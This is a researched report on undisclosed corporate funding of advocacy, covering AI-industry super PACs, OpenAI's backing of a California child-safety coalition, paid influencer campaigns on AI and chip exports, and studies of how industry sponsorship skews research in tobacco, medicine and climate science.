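Think Big reported paying 96.8 per cent of its spending, about $6.5 million, to Lantern Production Consultants LLC. American Mission reported paying 94.4 per cent, about $4.1 million, to Summit Ridge Media Group LLC. Both companies registered in Delaware on 30 October 2025 and gave addresses at mail centres in Nevada. Campaign Legal Center found no website for either company and no clients outside the network. It doubts that two companies this new provided everything from polling to television advertising. It alleges that they passed the money to other firms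 whose names the super PACs should have reported.

The legal question is how independent the companies were. In 1983 the FEC decided that a campaign need not list its media firm's subcontractors if the firm was separate, had negotiated its contract at arm's length and expected to have other clients. It has enforced the disclosure rule when a firm merely passed on money. In one such case, a Senate candidate admitted routing payments through his media firm to hide his use of a phone-bank company connected with the white supremacist David Duke.

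The AI complaint could still fail. The FEC dismissed a much larger complaint about Donald Trump's 2020 campaign committees, and three commissioners who voted to dismiss it read the rule narrowly. Campaign Legal Center (2022) sued over that decision. The evidence about Lantern and Summit Ridge is also circumstantial, since Campaign Legal Center accepts that public records do not show whether they have their own staff. The claims remain allegations. Campaign Legal Center reported no FEC decision when it described the complaint again around June 2026, and the FEC keeps such cases confidential until it closes them.

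Campaign Legal Center suggests one fairly ordinary motive, which is that advertising firms might not want other clients to know they work against AI regulation or for a network supporting both parties.

### OpenAI and the child-safety coalition

A funder can also meet a legal duty to identify itself and still leave most people unaware of its role. OpenAI's funding of the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition in California is a recent example. In 2025 OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a child advocacy group, backed rival ballot measures on children's use of chatbots. On 9 January 2026 Common Sense Media (2026) announced that the two would support a single measure, which it had written. The measure would require age checks, parental controls and independent safety audits, and ban advertising aimed at children. OpenAI's support was therefore public from the start.

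OpenAI's role in the coalition also appeared in an official record. On 22 January Ann O'Leary signed OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a California form on which a limited liability company involved in campaign funding identifies its owners. The coalition's name on the form includes the words "sponsored by OpenAI". The form also lists a figure of $61 billion, which is in the section on who owns the OpenAI company that filed it and is not a donation. The form does not show how much OpenAI gave the coalition. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI Turns Out to Be Sneakily Backed by OpenAI* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company had pledged $10 million to promote the measure.

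The groups that the coalition invited to join learned much less. *OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition Around Rules It Stands to Profit From* (Zukas, 2026) summarises the *San Francisco Standard*'s investigation of the coalition's emails. In February the emails described the initiative as "sponsored by Common Sense", and OpenAI's name appeared only in the small print of an attached flyer. In March the coalition's public relations firms asked groups to endorse general principles of child safety, and the small-print mention of OpenAI was gone. The coalition launched publicly on 17 March with a website that did not mention OpenAI on its homepage or membership page.

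The February description was not exactly false, since Common Sense Media had written the measure. But a small charity deciding whether to lend its name would have wanted to know about OpenAI's funding. The newspaper later described the coalition as entirely funded by the company. Two of the 14 listed members resigned after learning of OpenAI's involvement, and another member only heard of it when the newspaper called. One non-profit leader would not accuse the organisers of "outright lying" but called the emails "pretty misleading". Josh Golin of the children's group Fairplay had declined to join because he did not want OpenAI to write its own rules for dealing with children, according to Futurism's *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding Their Work*.

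*Le groupe qui milite en faveur de l'obligation de vérification de l'âge* reports that an OpenAI executive and coalition members responded in a joint statement that they were fighting for the country's strictest law on AI and child safety. Their statement defended the policy, but the members who resigned were objecting to how the coalition had recruited them.

Even publicity that mentioned OpenAI could mislead. Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence* repeats a local television report that the company was "joining forces with" the coalition. Viewers would have learned that OpenAI was involved, but would probably have assumed that the coalition already existed and the company had decided to help it.

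In this case the funding was concealed, but the coalition did not cast doubt on a risk. It wanted new rules because chatbots can harm children, which is almost the reverse of the tobacco strategy. Critics thought the rules would be too weak. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, joined others in asking OpenAI to withdraw the measure, arguing that it would limit families' ability to sue. According to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*, John Bennett, whose organisation sponsors technology laws in California, pointed out that legislators would need a two-thirds majority to change the measure once voters had passed it.

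Zukas suggests another motive for OpenAI's support of the measure, noting that its chief executive, Sam Altman, also chairs a company that sells age verification. That is a conflict of interest, but it does not show why OpenAI supported the measure. Zukas's employer also has an interest in the subject, because it sells VPNs, which people can use to get round age checks.

OpenAI later argued for child-safety rules in its own name. In a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom on 28 August, it said it strongly supported Senate Bill 1119, the legislature's bill on children and companion chatbots (OpenAI, 2026).

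### Where to look

Anyone can search the main records for free. It helps to start with an organisation's legal name, which is often in the small print of its website, because a campaign's public name may not appear in any register.

| Where to search | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Form 990s, on the IRS website or ProPublica's Nonprofit Explorer | Grants made, directors, the highest-paid contractors |
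| Private foundations' tax returns | Gifts to the organisation, often with a stated purpose |
| FEC records | Super PACs' donors and the firms they paid directly |
| State election filings | A committee's full name, sometimes including its sponsor |
| Company registers | Formation dates and, in Britain, the people in control |
| The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine | Lists of donors or members that the organisation has since removed |
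| The industry documents archive at the University of California, San Francisco | Letters, plans and payments, mostly from older disputes |

Names and addresses can connect organisations that report no payments to each other. Transformer reported, for example, that American Resolve's secretary was also the president of Build American AI. Such an overlap is a reason to look further, but people in a small field often sit on several boards.

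Donations can be hard to add up correctly even when every donor is public. Campaign Legal Center's complaint lists $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz to Leading the Future, and another $50 million from their firm, for a total of $100 million. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (October 2026) used Federal Election Commission (FEC) records and put the combined total at $50 million. Double counting may explain the difference, because FEC records can show a partnership's donation once under the firm and again under each partner. Checking for entries that repeat money already counted helps avoid this error.

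A search may find no industry money because there was none, because the tax return is not yet due, or because the money came through DonorsTrust. Payment records also do not usually show what the funder wanted. Private letters, such as the one Joe Bast of the Heartland Institute wrote to Philip Morris, are more likely to show this.

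## Does the money change what is published?

Studies paid for by a company favour its products more often than other studies do. The strongest evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have compared thousands of trials. The gap was much wider among reviews of second-hand smoke. The reason for the gap is harder to establish. The money may have changed what authors wrote, or the company may have funded people who already agreed with it or published only the results it liked. Much less is known about think tanks, partly because many do not name their donors.

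### Influence, selection and selective publication

Suppose a company pays for ten published papers on its product and nine conclude that it is safe, while only five of ten independent papers do. The grants may have influenced the researchers, perhaps without their noticing, to choose milder wording or methods less likely to find harm. The company may instead have picked researchers who already thought the product was safe (a selection effect). It may also have paid for 20 studies and withheld the ten with the least welcome results. The published papers would look the same in each case.

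Other records can help separate these explanations. To detect influence, researchers can compare how an author's work changed after the grant with how the work of similar authors without a grant changed. If the funded authors held the same opinion all along, selection explains the match better. Detecting selective publication requires a list of all the studies that researchers began, including those they never published.

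Drug regulators keep lists of registered trials. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (Turner et al., 2008) compared 74 trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration with the versions in medical journals. The agency considered 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. It considered the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that made them look positive. In the journals, 94 per cent of the published trials appeared positive, while the agency considered 51 per cent of all 74 positive.

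Internal company documents can show influence directly. From 1996 the tobacco industry cited the "16 Cities Study" to argue that smoking restrictions at work were unnecessary because people breathed more smoke at home. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* (Barnes, Hammond and Glantz, 2006) used company documents and court records to trace the study's origins. In *Environmental Tobacco Smoke* (2007), a reply to the study's lead researcher, Barnes, Hammond and Glantz wrote that R.J. Reynolds had originated the study and exercised substantial control throughout. The study also combined workplaces that restricted smoking with those that did not, which made exposure at work look low.

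In another case, British American Tobacco ghost-wrote reports, edited by a marketing professor, that the International Advertising Association published in 1983 and 1986. The reports concluded that bans on tobacco advertising had not significantly reduced smoking. Davis (2008), in *British American Tobacco ghost-wrote reports on tobacco advertising bans*, identified the company as the real author from industry documents and court testimony. The main US tobacco trade association helped arrange for the professor to present the findings to Congress. The company clearly determined the reports' content, though the professor may have agreed with all of it.

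### Reviews of second-hand smoke

*Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, by Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero (1998), examined 106 reviews published from 1980 to 1995. Reviews summarise other people's studies, so those written at about the same time had much the same evidence to draw on. Yet 29 of the 31 reviews by authors with tobacco industry ties (94 per cent) concluded that second-hand smoke was not harmful, according to BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*. Only ten of the other 75 (13 per cent) reached that conclusion.

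Barnes and Bero then allowed for each review's quality, topic and year, and for whether it had been peer reviewed. An industry tie was the only factor that predicted the conclusion. The odds of a "not harmful" verdict were about 88 times as high for authors with a tie (odds ratio 88.4). Odds ratios can sound more dramatic than the underlying percentages, and here the share reaching that verdict was about seven times as high, at 94 per cent against 13 per cent. The estimate is also imprecise because only two of the industry-linked reviews found harm, but even the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval (16.4 to 476.5) is very large.

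These controls make it unlikely that the gap arose just because the industry's authors wrote worse or earlier reviews. They cannot rule out selection, because Barnes and Bero did not measure what the authors believed before they dealt with the industry. Tobacco companies sought sympathetic academics, so selection probably explains a good part of the gap. Three quarters of the reviews did not disclose who had funded them, so readers had little chance of allowing for either possibility.

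Reviewers can also hide a funder's role in the studies they cite. The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, a non-profit that Philip Morris International financed, paid for several reviews of newer nicotine products. *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs* reports that some of these reviews relied on industry-funded studies without saying so. One commissioned review of the relative risks of nicotine products did not list the studies it included, so nobody could check how much of its evidence was industry-funded. Much of the research on these products is industry-funded, so a fair review would have to use some of it, but the reviewers should have made this clear to readers.

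### Drugs and medical devices

Medical research is well suited to this kind of comparison. Most clinical trial reports name their funders, and trials of similar treatments often measure similar outcomes, as *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains. The main summary is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, an international organisation that pools medical evidence. It combined 75 papers that together compared more than 8,000 trials. The ratios below show how often each feature occurred in company-sponsored studies relative to other studies.

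| Feature of the study | Ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result on effectiveness favours the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusion favours the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Result on harms favours the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusion agrees with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

If half of independent studies found a product effective, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 per cent of sponsored ones did. Cochrane's reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for that ratio, low for conclusions and very low for harms. The figures on harms are too uncertain to show a difference in either direction.

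Sponsored studies did as well as others on most standard checks and better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment), so poor technique does not explain the gap. According to Medical Xpress (2017), a sponsor can affect a study in ways that such checks may miss, such as choosing a convenient question or adding "spin" to the conclusions. In sponsored studies, the conclusions agreed less with the results, which suggests that spin explains part of the gap.

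Sponsored trials may also get more favourable results for a more innocent reason. A company has most reason to pay for a large trial when earlier work suggests that the drug will succeed, so its trials would succeed more often even if everyone involved behaved perfectly. The reviewers concluded that sponsorship leads to more favourable findings, but a comparison of published trials can't show how much of the difference comes from sensible choices about what to test.

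Cochrane's searches ended in 2015, but later figures suggest company funding still makes a difference. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* includes 409 trials with company funding. The results favoured the sponsor's product in 92 per cent of those funded by industry alone and 80 per cent of those with mixed funding. Both shares are high, perhaps because successful trials attract more citations.

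Research on statins, which lower cholesterol, shows that the pattern depends on what the company needs. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that independent animal studies reported larger benefits than company-funded ones. This would make sense if companies use animal studies to decide whether to run an expensive human trial, because an exaggerated result would cost them money. Even so, 18 of 19 company-funded studies drew conclusions that favoured the drug, compared with 21 of 28 others, although this difference could be due to chance.

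Companies have a different interest in studies of whether a statin is worth its price, because health services use them to decide what to buy. According to *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?*, every company-sponsored study found that the statin it assessed compared favourably with the alternatives, including rival statins. These studies resemble think tank papers more than clinical trials do, because they depend on assumptions about future costs and benefits, and reasonable people can choose different ones.

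### Corporate gifts and comments to regulators

Before a US agency issues a rule, it generally has to publish a proposal, invite comments and consider them. Companies and non-profits both send comments, and when they agree, an official may think they reached the same view independently. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2018) tested whether gifts from the companies explained some of this agreement. It matched grants that large corporations' charitable foundations had reported on their tax forms with comments on federal rules from 2003 to 2015. The version published in 2021 extended the data to 2016.

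"Hall of Mirrors: Corporate Philanthropy and Strategic Advocacy" found that shortly after a company gave money to a non-profit, the non-profit became more likely to comment on rules that the company had also commented on. The timing suggests that the money had an effect, because shared interests alone would tend to lead both to comment on the same rules whether or not the company had just made a gift.

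When a company and several non-profits commented on the same rule, comments from the company's recent grantees resembled its own more closely than the other non-profits' comments did. Bertrand and colleagues checked that the grantees were not using similar words to express the opposite opinion. The agency's discussion of its final rule also resembled the company's comments more closely when recent grantees had commented.

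Bertrand and colleagues infer that companies use grants strategically to induce helpful comments. The timing supports this inference over the explanation that each company and its grantee simply shared a lasting interest, but it does not prove that anyone changed their mind. A company that expects a new rule on water pollution might give to a conservation group that has always preferred voluntary measures, and the group might use the money to pay an analyst to write its comment. The group would then comment soon after the gift and agree with the company without having changed its opinion. An official who counted the two comments as independent would still have been misled.

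The finding about final rules also needs care, because an agency can discuss an argument at length and still reject it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. When agencies cited a public comment, they made no accompanying change to the binding text in about two thirds of cases.

Separate evidence suggests that some companies choose recipients for political reasons. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020), in *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*, found that corporate foundations gave more to charities in a congressional district when its representative joined a committee that mattered to the company. They estimated that 6.3 per cent of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated. That amount is two and a half times what companies' political action committees contribute in a year, but the great majority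 of corporate giving would still have no political motive.

### Climate-sceptical organisations

Justin Farrell (2016), in *Corporate Funding and Ideological Polarization about Climate Change*, examined how funding related to what groups opposing action on climate change wrote. He gathered 40,785 texts by 164 organisations from 1993 to 2013, totalling more than 39 million words. A computer model sorted the texts into themes based on which words often appeared together. Farrell then compared organisations that had received money from ExxonMobil or the Koch family's foundations with those that had not.

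The funded organisations were more likely than unfunded ones to have produced texts meant to polarise the public on climate change. They also wrote about different themes, and the differences between the two groups changed over time. Farrell concluded that corporate funding influences the content of this material, but the comparison can't establish this, because ExxonMobil may have preferred to fund groups that already wrote about the subjects it cared about, or larger groups that published more on everything.

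The study compares what funded and unfunded sceptics wrote. It cannot show whether money turned anyone into a sceptic, because all 164 organisations belonged to the movement against climate action. Some of the "unfunded" groups may also have received company money through channels that hide the donor, which could make the difference between funded and unfunded groups look smaller than it is.

### Company ties in technology research

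*The Grey Hoodie Project*, which Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla first released in 2020, was an early attempt to count technology companies' ties to academics. They looked up 267 computer science professors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of the 149 whose research funding they could determine from public records, 77 (52 per cent) had received grants or awards directly from one of 14 large technology companies. The figure was 125 out of 148 (84 per cent) when they also counted student funding and past jobs.

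Abdalla and Abdalla were most concerned about professors who had published on the ethics of AI. Of the 33 for whom there was enough information, 19 (58 per cent) had received direct funding from the companies and 32 (97 per cent) had some tie to them. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that researchers who depend on such money will tend to choose questions that suit the companies, even if nobody intends this.

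One objection is that nearly everyone in computer science has such a tie. The definition includes internships and student fellowships at any point in a career, and the figures for AI ethics are not far above those for the whole field. Mohamed Abdalla disclosed that he had been an intern at Google himself. When 32 of 33 researchers have ties, there is almost nobody to compare them with. Abdalla and Abdalla also did not compare the conclusions of funded and unfunded professors, so their figures show how common the ties were in 2020 but not what effect they had.

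*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, a preprint by Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), used a narrower definition that left a comparison group. It examined 295 articles on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. An article had a "disclosable tie" if any author had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received funding from one of them or collaborated with its employees. The tie had to fall within the three to five years for which the journals ask authors to declare competing interests.

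By this definition, 49 per cent of the articles had ties to industry, but a reader could have identified only 20 per cent from the articles themselves. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42 per cent had a disclosable tie. The most common type of tie was collaboration with a company employee, and some scientists would dispute that writing a paper with someone at Microsoft creates a conflict of interest. But the search also missed much of the funding. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked journal editors' CVs, only 14 per cent of the years in which a company had funded an editor appeared in the public sources they used for authors.

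Ties were concentrated among a few prominent people. Only 21 per cent of the 1,210 authors had ties, but almost all of those with six or more of these articles did. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also estimate that about 80 per cent of the articles had a tie through an author, editor or reviewer. This estimate is less certain because it assumes that anonymous reviewers had ties as often as the 82 who allowed the journals to name them.

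The study came closest to measuring an effect on content by sorting the articles into five topics. In three of these, including mental health, the share of articles with industry ties was about the same as in the whole sample. Ties were more common in research on how people share misinformation and less common in research on how platforms themselves behave. Social media companies presumably prefer research on users' choices to research on the design of their products. The pattern resembles the tobacco industry's support for research into other causes of cancer.

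Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether industry ties changed scientists' research interests or companies supported people who were already studying users. They compared topics and did not test whether articles with ties were more favourable to the companies. They kept their data private to avoid identifying individuals, which makes it harder for others to check how they classified the ties.

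### Think tanks

There seems to be no pooled estimate for think tanks like the one Cochrane produced for drug trials. Think tanks don't register their studies in advance, and two papers on the same tax may have no outcome in common. Funding is also harder to establish than it is for drug trials. Brulle could not trace about three quarters of the income of the groups he studied, so researchers can't be sure that a think tank without known corporate money has none.

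Ideology also makes a comparison harder. Tran and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Furnas, LaPira and Wang, which examined the science used by congressional committees and think tanks on each side of American politics. Of the scientific papers cited, only 5 per cent were cited by both sides. Two think tanks could therefore rely on very different research even if neither takes company money.

Tran and colleagues counted the sources cited in 2,664 comments about AI that companies, non-profits, universities and others sent to US agencies. In comments of equal length, companies cited the fewest sources, and civil society groups cited about 2.3 times as many as companies. These results don't show whether funding changes what civil society groups publish, because Tran and colleagues did not record who funded them. Researchers would need to match grants to comments, as Bertrand and colleagues did,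 to find out whether groups funded by AI companies repeat those companies' arguments.

On present evidence, company money probably affects how much think tanks publish on a subject, and which arguments they emphasise, more than which side they take. The funded groups in Farrell's study differed from other sceptics in their output and themes, and the non-profits in Bertrand and colleagues' study commented on more of the rules that mattered to their donors. Neither study gives a figure that would apply to a typical think tank, and the ratios from medicine do not apply either. Policy papers leave more room for judgement than drug trials, which could widen the gap between funded and unfunded work. But selection probably explains more of that gap than it does in medicine, because think tanks advertise their opinions and a company can easily find one that already agrees with it.

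## What does the AI industry fund, and what do those groups say about risk?

AI companies, their executives and their investors fund super PACs, trade associations, think tanks and non-profits that need not name their donors. The best-documented spending is on elections, often through advertisements that do not mention AI. The groups that discuss AI policy claim that AI is safe less often than they warn that regulation will cost too much or help China. Public records show who funds some of these groups, but nobody has established who funds others, or who paid for several social media campaigns that favoured the chip maker Nvidia.

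| Organisation | Type | Technology money | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Edge Project | 501(c)(4) | Meta | Strong for the early years, but later donors are unnamed |
| Leading the Future | Super PAC | Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, Greg and Anna Brockman | Election filings |
| Build American AI | 501(c)(4) | Leading the Future | Election filings for $500,000, with other donors unnamed |
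| Innovation Council Action | 501(c)(4) | Unknown | No donor identified |
| ITIF and the R Street Institute | Think tanks | Google, among others | Published lists of supporters or recipients |
| Chamber of Progress | Trade association | Its corporate partners | Published list |

AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to industry-affiliated political groups before the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). This total includes money from Anthropic, which supports candidates who want stricter rules, so it does not measure how much the industry spent against regulation.

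### The American Edge Project

Facebook, now called Meta, was funding a campaign against technology regulation before AI became a major political issue, through the American Edge Project, a 501(c)(4) that started in late 2019. The group's first tax return, which runs to October 2020, shows a single donation of $4 million, and a Facebook spokesperson told the *Washington Post* in May 2020 that the company was contributing. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog critical of large technology companies, concluded in *Funding the Fight Against Antitrust* that Facebook was the only donor. That inference is sound for the first return.

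Transformer's *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads* puts Meta's funding of American Edge at $38 million for the 2019 and 2020 financial years combined. The evidence for later years is weaker. American Edge received another $47.5 million the following year from a source it did not name. Meta seems the most likely source, but that is a guess.

In 2020 American Edge gave between $7,500 and $25,000 each to eight of its 24 member organisations, several of which then published articles supporting its message. One was the National Black Chamber of Commerce, which received $10,000. Facebook had included the chamber in its own list of the groups it supported from 2015 to 2019 but dropped it in 2020, so anyone who checked only that list would have thought the support had ended.

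The largest grant, $25,000, went to the Lexington Institute, a conservative national security think tank. In October 2020 it published a 21-page paper arguing that the United States would lose its position as the leading economic and military power if its technology sector faltered. The last page disclosed that American Edge had paid for the paper, but readers would also have needed to know who funded American Edge to trace the source of the money. The institute may well have believed the argument already, and the grant was small for a Washington think tank, so the money probably paid for a paper on a convenient subject more than it changed the institute's opinion.

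Four of the groups that received grants posted the same American Edge advertisement about national security on 30 September or 1 October 2020. One of them, the Trade Alliance to Promote Prosperity, otherwise wrote mostly about health care costs and drug prices.

In 2021, American Edge campaigned mainly against a set of antitrust bills. One of the opinion polls it commissioned found that 81 per cent of voters thought it dangerous for the United States to fall behind other countries in technology, but voters could believe this and still want to break up Facebook. Its advertisements warned that the bills would strengthen America's adversaries.

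Three years later American Edge used much the same warning against AI regulation. Transformer found in Meta's advertising records that the group spent $150,000 to $190,000 on more than 150 Facebook advertisements between February and June 2024. In them, American Edge argued mainly that regulation would hurt small businesses and that China would overtake the United States. One advertisement called AI regulation "pro-China legislation". American Edge did not dispute in these arguments that AI could be dangerous. The advertisements also did not specify which bills it opposed, so readers could not check whether a particular rule would have either effect.

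Doug Kelly, the chief executive of American Edge, replied that China had a $1.4 trillion plan to replace the United States as the world's technology leader. China's ambitions are real, but American Edge had made the same argument against antitrust law, which suggests that the argument was not based on anything specific to AI.

### Leading the Future

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has large investments in AI, launched the super PAC Leading the Future in August 2025 with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among its backers. The PAC favours a single set of federal rules that would leave companies more freedom than the laws some states have passed.

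These funding links are among the best proved. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) used election filings to put the network's income at $125 million from Brockman, his wife Anna, Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's two founders. That total may count some of the firm's money twice. Adding the Brockmans' $25 million to Reuters' lower figure for the firm and its founders gives a total nearer $75 million.

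Leading the Future passed $20 million each to two other super PACs, Think Big, which appeals to Democrats, and American Mission, which appeals to Republicans. In Utah, Think Big promoted a Democrat who had "fought back against MAGA", while American Mission called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns by super PACs funded by the AI industry, on both sides of the regulation debate, and found that the ads often did not mention AI.

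Advertisements like these cannot spread doubt about the dangers of AI, so they are not politicised scepticism, but they may help the industry by deterring legislators from regulating it. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, and he lost a congressional primary in June 2026. A legislator elsewhere could take that as a warning without hearing any argument about AI.

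The network had mixed results in the midterm elections on 3 November. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, 41 of the network's 48 candidates won, with two races still undecided. But many were in safe seats. White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) points out that in competitive races, most of the money from AI and cryptocurrency super PACs went to losing candidates. The most surprising defeat was that of Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. American Mission and Building the Future, a newer super PAC with close links to the network, had spent $4.8 million supporting her. Leading the Future intends to spend again in 2028, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

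### Build American AI's paid messages

Leading the Future created Build American AI, a 501(c)(4), to campaign on policy. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* reported that the group planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising within months. Election filings show that Build American AI had received $500,000 from Leading the Future by the end of 2025, but the rest of its income is unknown.

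In early 2026 Build American AI claimed to have more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that it had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on advertisements to collect people's contact details, or a little over a dollar per name. Those people chose to sign up, but the advertisements invited them to help America "beat China", which many could have supported without having an opinion on whether states should regulate AI.

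The group also paid social media influencers to make its case. The journalist Taylor Lorenz learned of this when a marketing agency, SM4, invited her to take part, and described the campaign in *WIRED*. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026) reproduces much of her article. At first, influencers who normally posted about family life or sport praised American AI. Agencies then offered $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's progress as a threat. In a sample script, the speaker worried that China would obtain her children's data and ended with "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!"

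Some influencers labelled their posts as advertisements without saying who had paid. The Insider's Russian-language report *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ* found that one post, from 1 April, was later updated to name Build American AI. The evidence of payment is strong because it includes the offer to Lorenz, a briefing document and confirmation from other influencers. The scripts sound like spontaneous personal worries, so omitting the payer's name is more misleading than it would be in an ordinary advertisement.

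More serious allegations concern fake accounts. According to the newsletter Obsolete, Lorenz and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, connected Build American AI with two accounts on X, "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer". The second posed as an opponent of AI and posted violent language and a picture of an assault rifle. If the connection is right, the campaign invented an extreme opponent to make real ones look dangerous. In an earlier case, Johnston found that Build American AI had paid a contractor that used AI-generated "journalists" against the industry's critics. Leading the Future replied that a vendor had used the service without its knowledge and that it had dismissed the vendor.

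### Is the network separate from OpenAI?

The Tech Oversight Project calls the network OpenAI-funded in its headline, which OpenAI denies. *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (OpenAI, 1 June 2026) stated that the company had made no donations to super PACs and did not direct Leading the Future, and described the Brockmans' support as personal. OpenAI also criticised astroturfing (making a paid campaign look like a spontaneous public movement) and promised to argue "in our own name", a standard that the child-safety coalition it had funded in California did not meet.

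Build American AI is not a super PAC, so the June statement did not rule out OpenAI donations to it. But an OpenAI spokesperson had told *WIRED* in May that the company had provided neither group with "funding or any other support".

Obsolete, whose author is a critic of OpenAI, collects the evidence against the company's denial that it is a funder. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, took part in the early conversations that led to Leading the Future, along with Brockman and an Andreessen Horowitz executive. *WIRED* reported that Lehane helped set up the group. He says he is not involved in its daily decisions and has given it no feedback since it launched. Brockman told *WIRED* that his political donations served OpenAI's mission. In June, Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, called OpenAI a funder in a text message to a journalist.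 OpenAI again denied this.

Leamer's message is the only direct evidence that OpenAI itself paid. He should know who funds his group, but he may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for its president. No published record shows a corporate donation. Lehane's role is a bigger problem for OpenAI's account of its independence, because he is a senior employee who reportedly helped to start the group, and the June statement discusses only the Brockmans. OpenAI could be truthful in denying that it directs the group now and still have helped to create it.

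Policymakers in Washington may not notice the distinction anyway. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist, wrote that people in the field regularly hear congressional offices attribute Leading the Future's positions to OpenAI. Brockman has since limited his involvement. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* cites a *New York Times* report that he backed out of giving another $25 million in September.

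### Innovation Council Action

Innovation Council Action, a group closer to President Trump, appeared at the end of March 2026. Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, announced that it would spend $100 million supporting the president's AI agenda, and David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump, endorsed it. Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign* describes this as AI industry money but reports that the group had disclosed nothing about its donors, so the industry's role is plausible but unproved.

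Popular Information also found web pages that the group had taken offline, which called concerns about AI's effect on jobs, energy use and safety "hoaxes". The pages deny risk much more plainly than anything in American Edge's advertisements. But because the group removed them, they are better evidence of a message it considered than of one that reached many people.

Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* searched federal and state records in June and found no spending by the group, despite its announced $100 million budget. It also found that an officer had filed to dissolve the group on 29 April and reversed the filing 11 minutes later. A spokesperson maintained that earlier reports of the group's spending and structure were accurate. As a 501(c)(4), the group could have spent money in ways that election records don't show, but its announced budget alone is not evidence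 that it ran a campaign.

### Campaigns about chip exports

On 14 January 2026, Trump formally approved the sale of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. The next day, about a dozen conservative influencers began attacking the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill that would let Congress review and block exports of advanced AI chips to hostile countries. Several called it a Democratic plot, although a Republican had introduced it and all its co-sponsors were Republicans.

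Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, an investigation by the Midas Project, compared the wording of the posts. Eight accounts mentioned winning or losing the "AI race", which is weak evidence of coordination because the phrase is so common. Two used the phrase "Democrats and their Deep State partners". Two also typed a lowercase L instead of a capital I in the "AI" of the bill's name, an error that people usually make by copying text. The "Deep State" phrase and the typo make it very likely that some of the influencers worked from shared material.

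They do not show that anyone paid for the posts. Johnston, who wrote the article, acknowledged that political allies might have circulated the talking points for free. Several of the accounts had apparently taken part in earlier campaigns by Influenceable, a company that pays conservatives to post, but he did not claim that it had organised this one. The bill could have cost Nvidia billions of dollars in sales, and its chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, opposed the bill openly.

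The Midas Project had better evidence of payment by November. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reported on 16 November that more than 80 influencers had probably taken money to promote articles about AI. It traced their links, which usually sent a reader's browser briefly through mycreator.studio to record the influencer and the campaign before opening the article. Many of the links ended with a tag naming Urban Legend, a marketing company. Under an archived copy of its terms, Urban Legend paid creators for results such as clicks and sign-ups.

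The method revealed at least two dozen AI campaigns and many more on other subjects. Most of the AI campaigns either promoted the administration's position on chips and China or attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke". Only three of the promoted articles took a cautious or pro-safety view of AI. Some of the articles may themselves have been advertisements, since four of the five from the website Trending Politics were categorised as "sponsored".

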